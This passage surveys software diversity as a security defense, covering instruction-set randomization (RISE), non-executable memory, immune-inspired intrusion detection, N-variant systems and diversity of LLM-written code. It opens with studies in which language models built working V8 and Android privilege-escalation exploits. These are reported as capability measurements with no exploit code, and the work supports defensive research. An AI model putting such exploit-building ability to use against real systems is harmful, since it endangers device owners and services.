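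*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, ExploitBench, which ran the more advanced exploits against several random memory layouts so that any exploit that relied on a fixed address would fail. Mythos Preview still gained full control of V8 for 21 of 41 flaws.

By November 2026, publicly available models could do similar work on phones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) built a system that starts from published Linux repairs and looks for Android phones that have not yet received them. It produced 17 exploits, at a median cost of $321, that let an ordinary app take over the phone even with KASLR and other defenses on. In 170 trials, each on a freshly started virtual phone, the median exploit worked 90% of the time. KASLR picks a new location at each start, so these exploits evidently did not depend on one particular layout.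 They began from an app already on the phone, so they do not contradict the earlier failure of remote attacks on Linux.

### Scrambling the instructions

Forrest's group had meanwhile worked on instruction-set randomization, which gives each program a secret encoding of its instructions so that code from outside turns into nonsense. ASLR instead hides where code is. The 1997 paper had proposed system calls specific to each machine, but not instruction-set randomization. Cohen's 1993 proposal to encode programs in new symbols was closer to it. In 2003, Barrantes and colleagues built a prototype called RISE (Randomized Instruction Set Emulation).

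When a program starts, RISE generates a secret random key as long as the program's code. It combines each byte of code with the corresponding byte of the key by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same key again restores the original. For example, the instruction byte 10110000 and the key byte 01101101 give 11011101, and combining the result with 01101101 gives 10110000 again. RISE keeps the scrambled code in memory and unscrambles each instruction just before it runs.

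An attacker puts injected code into memory while the program is running, so RISE never scrambles it but still "unscrambles" it before execution. Each key byte is equally likely to have any of its 256 values, so each resulting byte is too, whatever byte the attacker sent. The processor receives random instructions and the program usually crashes. The method doesn't depend on how the code got in, so it also covers flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

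Ordinary processors have a fixed instruction set, so the researchers used Valgrind, an emulator that runs programs in software. They didn't need to recompile the programs or see their source code. But some libraries stored tables of addresses among their instructions, and RISE scrambled these too. Programs then read the tables as data, without unscrambling them, and jumped to random places. This was an example of the hidden dependencies that the 1997 paper had warned randomization would expose, and the researchers had to add a special check for it.

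Barrantes and colleagues tested 14 attacks, two artificial and twelve from a commercial toolkit. All 14 worked on unprotected programs and failed under RISE. But nine also failed under plain Valgrind, because running the program in an emulator was enough to disrupt them, so the evidence for scrambling comes from the other five.

In a separate experiment on the effects of random instructions, the researchers took code that opens a command shell with administrator privileges, scrambled it in 30,000 different ways and ran each version. The program crashed 29,945 times, or 99.82%, and apparently went into an endless loop the other 55 times. It never opened a shell. If the true success rate had been above about 1 in 10,000, at least one version would very likely have opened a shell. The test program was small, though, so most random addresses were invalid and caused an immediate crash. In a larger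 program, more random jumps would land on real code, with less predictable effects. Three real attacks on server programs under RISE ran fewer than five instructions on average before the program stopped.

RISE made programs about 5% slower than they were under Valgrind alone, but Valgrind itself is very slow. The key and the private copies of shared libraries each took up about as much memory as the code they protected. Barrantes and colleagues hoped that a faster emulator would make the method practical.

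Gaurav Kc, Angelos Keromytis and Vassilis Prevelakis independently proposed instruction-set randomization at the same 2003 conference, using an emulator for a whole system.

### Why non-executable memory became standard

Instruction-set randomization stops only attacks that inject machine code. Return-to-libc attacks reuse code that RISE has scrambled properly, so it runs as usual. The method also doesn't stop attacks that change only data, such as a password file. It suits programs whose trusted code all comes from the local disk. Barrantes and colleagues considered JavaScript in web browsers a poor candidate because most of it arrives over the network and no clear boundary separates trusted code from the rest.

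The attacker might also discover the key. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the shortest injected code that has a visible effect. If the key stays the same, one byte takes at most 256 guesses, but four bytes could take more than four billion. Most attack code was dozens of bytes long, and wrong guesses would cause crashes that an administrator could notice. In 2006 Yoav Weiss and Gabriela Barrantes described attacks designed for RISE, including ones that use a leaked key to scramble the injected code in advance. Even when RISE prevents a takeover, the attacked program crashes, so an attacker can still keep a server out of service.

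The rule that memory may be writable or executable, but not both, stops the same kind of attack more simply, because the processor will not run injected code and there is no key to guess or steal. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues acknowledge in their longer article, *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation*, that RISE does much the same job as PaX's non-executable pages. Return-to-libc attacks get around both defenses.

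In 2003 RISE still had some advantages. Common Intel-compatible processors could not mark individual pages as non-executable, so enforcing the rule in software slowed programs considerably. A strict version of the rule also prevented Java from generating machine code in memory and then running it. With RISE, an administrator could exempt Java and protect everything else. But AMD added a non-executable setting for pages to its 64-bit processors in 2003, Intel followed in 2004, and Microsoft began using it in Windows XP that year. Programs such as Java could ask the operating system to make particular pages executable. This left little reason to run everything in an emulator, as RISE did.

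Non-executable memory, which works the same way on every computer, replaced a randomized defense against code injection. It could do so because injected code sits in writable memory, which the processor can check directly. A similar check can't block existing code that an attacker reuses, because the program must be able to run that code too. Hiding the code's address was therefore still worthwhile, and operating systems came to use ASLR and non-executable memory together.

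## How far biology has guided security design

The 1997 paper used ecosystems, breeding programs and immunity as examples of why variety helps. Forrest later made a stronger claim, telling LSA Magazine (2017) that "biology is the true science of security". The article was about attacks that spread among Internet-connected household devices like a virus through a community of organisms. If the claim is right, designs taken from living things should make good defenses for computers. Forrest's group had tried several such designs besides diversity.

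### Defenses modeled on the immune system

The vertebrate immune system has to recognize invaders it has never encountered. It produces a huge variety of detectors at random, then destroys or restrains those that match the body's own cells. The rest should match only foreign material. In 1994 Forrest and colleagues used this process, called negative selection, to detect files that a virus had altered. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, judged that the method had no clear advantage over storing a checksum (a short fingerprint) of each file, and that a later version for networks examined too little of the traffic to detect many kinds of attack.

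Immune cells also inspect protein fragments on the surface of other cells, which can reveal a virus inside. The group's counterpart to these fragments was short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Their 1996 monitor learned which sequences a program normally produced and reported unfamiliar ones. It detected many kinds of intrusion with few false alarms and inspired much further research. However, attackers learned to imitate normal sequences, and administrators could not easily tell what an alarm meant.

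Somayaji then built pH, short for "process homeostasis", which slows programs that behave oddly instead of stopping them. No commercial product had adopted it by 2007, although Hewlett-Packard sold some routers with a simpler, related mechanism that limits how fast a machine can open new connections.

### Is randomized software biological?

Diversity had more practical success, in the form of ASLR. Yet Somayaji, a co-author of the 1997 paper, wrote that although researchers had framed the problem biologically, the solutions "are not biological at all". In living things, sex produces individuals that are unique but similar, death makes room for new variants, and speciation lets related groups grow further apart. ASLR involves none of these processes. The operating system randomizes the memory layout, and a layout that withstands an attack has no effect on later ones.

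Somayaji is right about where the variety comes from, but the 1997 argument relied only on variety providing protection, and variety protects however the differences arose.

Forrest returned to the comparison with a large group of biologists and security researchers in *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that the two fields match much more closely on diversity than on other aspects of defense, and that address randomization is probably the most widely deployed form of engineered diversity in computing. But they found that diversity is more widespread in biology and occurs at more levels. Within one body, immune cells carry different random receptors. Individuals of a species differ in their MHC genes, which determine which fragments of a pathogen immune cells can detect. Songbird species have evolved distinctive egg patterns that are harder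 for cuckoos to imitate, and in some species the patterns also differ from bird to bird. In computing, by contrast, nearly all machines use one of a few operating systems and chip designs.

Natural selection maintains variety in MHC genes, but in software somebody has to keep producing it. This difference matters more than the source of the variety. Pathogens adapt to the common MHC variants, so individuals with rare ones have an advantage, which keeps the rare variants in the population. Users of an uncommon operating system get a similar benefit, but Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues write in a revised version of the paper, published in 2023, that economic and logistical factors strongly encourage standardization.

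The first of Somayaji's two further objections is that ASLR depends on a secret, while living things are bad at keeping secrets. People give away their genomes whenever they lose a hair. Organisms can tolerate such leaks because a virus cannot read a genome and redesign itself to match. It adapts through mutation and selection over many generations, whereas a human attacker can use a leaked address immediately.

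The second objection is that organisms have expendable parts. A body can lose thousands of cells with little effect, but one corrupted bit can crash a computer. This matters because ASLR and RISE often turn a takeover into a crash, which is worthwhile only if the crashed program is easy to replace. Replacement has become easier. According to the 2023 version of the paper, cloud applications increasingly consist of containers, self-sufficient packages of software that can multiply and be destroyed much like immune cells. But expendable parts can also help the attacker, as Apache's replaceable child processes helped Shacham and colleagues.

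Somayaji replied to such doubts that computer scientists had hardly tried biology yet. They had borrowed a handful of ideas, each simple enough to summarize in a few sentences, so Somayaji took the failures as a sign that the approach was immature, not that biology was the wrong model. They had gone no further, in Somayaji's view, because living systems depend on tangled feedback loops that are hard to understand, predict or debug, so computer scientists "throw the biology away as soon as it is possible".

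The reply describes the research fairly, but it could also be used to excuse many failures. Forrest's strong claim would have better support from a successful defense that engineers would probably not have found without biology. Diversity is a doubtful example, because engineers were already using it against bugs in the 1970s. System-call monitoring is a better example, though Somayaji admitted that little of the original biology remained in it.

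### Random changes that leave a program working

Somayaji thought in 2007 that methods based on sexual reproduction could not be applied directly to conventional programs, but Forrest and colleagues soon used them to repair bugs. Their method creates many versions of a faulty program, combines code from different versions, adds random mutations and discards the versions that perform worst. Forrest told LSA Magazine that it often fixes bugs, though not always the way a person might.

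Such a search could hardly succeed if almost every random change broke the program. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry, Forrest and colleagues measured how often random changes break programs. They called a mutation neutral if the changed program still passed all its tests. Each mutation copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces, without writing any new code. They mutated source code and, separately, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. They changed only code that the tests ran, because changes elsewhere would nearly always have looked harmless.

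The 22 programs ranged from short sorting routines to a web server and compression software, with about 159,000 lines of C and 23,151 tests in total. On average, 36.8% of the mutations were neutral, and the rate was at least 21.2% in every program. One reason is that a job can usually be done in more than one way. A routine that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part works just as well in the opposite order.

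Passing tests does not make a program correct, so the figure might only reflect poor tests. Schulte and colleagues addressed this by studying programs they could test thoroughly. Their tests for four sorting routines ran every instruction, and 26.7% of mutations were still neutral. They also examined 35 neutral versions of one routine by hand and found that all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that did not matter, and six did unnecessary work.

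Many neutral mutations are therefore harmless. But the average for the 14 real-world programs was 43.7%, and weak tests probably explain part of the gap. In the image software tiff, 90.4% of changes to low-level instructions passed a suite of only ten tests. Relying on such tests is a serious security weakness because a mutation could delete an input-length check, creating a buffer overflow, and the program would still pass every test that used inputs of normal length.

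Schulte and colleagues proposed using neutral variants to find unnoticed bugs. An operator would run many variants on the same input, and any difference in their behavior would point to a possible bug and the code involved. As a first trial, they planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants per program, without using the tests that would reveal the planted bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant behaved correctly where the original failed.

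However, only 207 of the 55,000 variants (less than 0.4%) avoided even one of the bugs, so a handful of variants chosen at random would usually share all of the original's bugs. Schulte and colleagues also left open how to decide automatically which variant is right when the variants' outputs differ.

Recalling this research in February 2026, Forrest told ASU News that many random changes to a program have no observable effect, much as in living things, although people think of a program as a "glass house of cards". Forrest called this one piece of evidence that computing is becoming more like biology. The 2012 measurements support the resemblance, but they don't show a trend because they covered each program at a single point in time. Schulte and colleagues suggested that decades of editing had favored code that tolerates changes, but they did not test this.

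### Running several variants at once

ASLR and stack padding make machines differ from one another, but each machine still runs only one version of a program. An N-variant system runs several versions of a program on the same input and compares what they do, so an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

Cox, Evans and colleagues, in *N-Variant Systems* (2006), built one for the Apache web server. With two variants, it works like this:

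1. The system gives both variants the same incoming request.
2. Both process the request. When one of them makes a system call, for instance to read a file or send a reply, it waits for the other.
3. A monitor checks that both have made the same call. If they have, the operating system carries it out once and gives both variants the result.
4. If the calls differ or one variant crashes, the monitor treats this as an attack. It blocks the call and restarts both variants from a safe state.

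In one design, the first variant uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0 bit, and the second only addresses that begin with a 1. Ordinary requests contain no memory addresses, so both variants handle them identically. If an exploit supplies a complete address, that address can be valid in only one variant, and the other variant crashes. The attack fails even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works and has leaked addresses. A single bit of difference is enough, while ASLR needs many.

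A second design does the same job as RISE without a secret key. It puts a tag before every instruction, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other, and the system blocks any instruction with the wrong tag. Injected code can have the right tags for only one variant, so the system blocks it in the other.

The protection covers only attacks that depend on the property that differs between the variants. An overflow that only changes neighboring data may have the same effect in both. An attacker who overwrites only the lower part of an existing address leaves its first bit correct in each variant. Harmless differences can also cause false alarms, for example if a program does several things at once and the variants do them in a different order.

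The other drawback is slower performance. On a lightly loaded server, the address design lengthened response times by about 18%. At full load, the server handled 48% less traffic with the address design, because it had to do all its computing twice, and 63% less with instruction tags.

An attacker can still interrupt the service by forcing restarts. Forrest's list of publications in *CyberBio* includes a co-written 2019 paper on defeating denial-of-service attacks in a self-managing N-variant system. It also includes a 2016 paper on a system for surviving and recovering from attacks, and *Back to the future* (2022), on running several versions of microservices, the small programs that each do one job in a larger web application. Dividing an application this way could limit the overhead, since an operator can duplicate one vulnerable part instead of the whole.

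### Why independently written versions fail together

Cox and colleagues produced their variants mechanically, so they knew exactly how the variants differed. N-version programming relies instead on separate teams making different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 independently written versions of a program and found that the versions did not fail independently, because different people had made mistakes that showed up on the same inputs.

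Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the usual explanation, a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

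E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that half of all versions fail on each input in a hard 1%, and that none fail on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

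In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions developed in different ways. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. It therefore helps to combine developers who find different things difficult.

### Versions written by language models

Language models make new versions of a program easy to produce, and those versions might fail on different inputs than programs written by people. Almeida and colleagues tested this with three programming-contest problems. They asked 14 models for solutions in four programming languages and compared these with thousands of older solutions by people. A pair of programs counted as failing only if both gave wrong answers to the same test. The researchers discarded the least reliable programs until the rest had a chosen average failure rate, then calculated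 how many times less often a pair failed than a single program.

| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Programs written by different models still tended to fail together, which Almeida and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Pairs of one human and one model program usually did best. In some groups of programs for the 3n+1 problem, these mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. On the Factovisors problem, they failed together much more often than independent programs would.

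A large ratio can also mislead. Pairing human programs with those of weaker, downloadable models on 3n+1 gave an improvement of more than 2.9 million times, but Almeida and colleagues explain that the human program accounted for almost all of it. The problems were also short exercises, and the models may have seen solutions in training. The ratios are harder to apply to security because they are averages over a fixed set of tests, while an attacker looks for the rare input that defeats both versions.

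Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, applied language models to more realistic software, in this case agreement protocols, which let several computers keep identical copies of data even if some fail. A typical protocol tolerates one faulty computer out of four, but if all four run the same code, one bug can affect them all. PatchyBFT uses the models to rewrite the code one function at a time. It keeps a rewrite only if the result compiles, passes the existing tests, works alongside unmodified copies, and differs enough from the original in both source code and machine code.

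The study covered 4,945 rewrites. Every check was passed by 6.5% of the rewrites from downloadable models and 19.4% of those from a commercial model. The accepted rewrites could replace up to 65% of a program's code. In a separate trial, models removed three known bugs from functions they were rewriting, although nobody had told them about the bugs. But one rewrite of a function that recognizes duplicate requests left out a necessary condition, and the computers running it stopped responding in time.

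Vogel and colleagues calculate that a system could stay safe even if rewriting introduced faults into 10% of functions, provided the faults were at least 90% independent and attackers could exploit only a few percent of them. They acknowledge that they have not shown such independence. Their checks establish that the versions look different, but Knight and Leveson's programs also looked different, and their failures were not independent.

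### Why diversification is still rare

Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rising From the Ashes* that four obstacles have kept most forms of software diversification from wide use. A defense that keeps changing a system has to do so faster than attackers adapt, often within seconds. Few people have the necessary expertise in compilers and operating systems. A scheme designed for one application rarely suits another. Nobody has a general method for deciding what to vary and how often, given the effects on speed, compatibility and how easily the software can be checked for correctness.

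ASLR largely avoids these obstacles. The operating system chooses a layout when a program starts, and a few specialists could write the mechanism once for almost every program. More thorough changes, such as rewriting functions, face all four obstacles.

Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help by analyzing each system, generating variants for it and scheduling the changes, but they did not test this. The PatchyBFT results suggest that checking the variants will be harder than producing them, since about four in five rewrites by the commercial model either didn't work or were too similar to the original. Making variants easier to produce also would not remove the commercial reasons to standardize.
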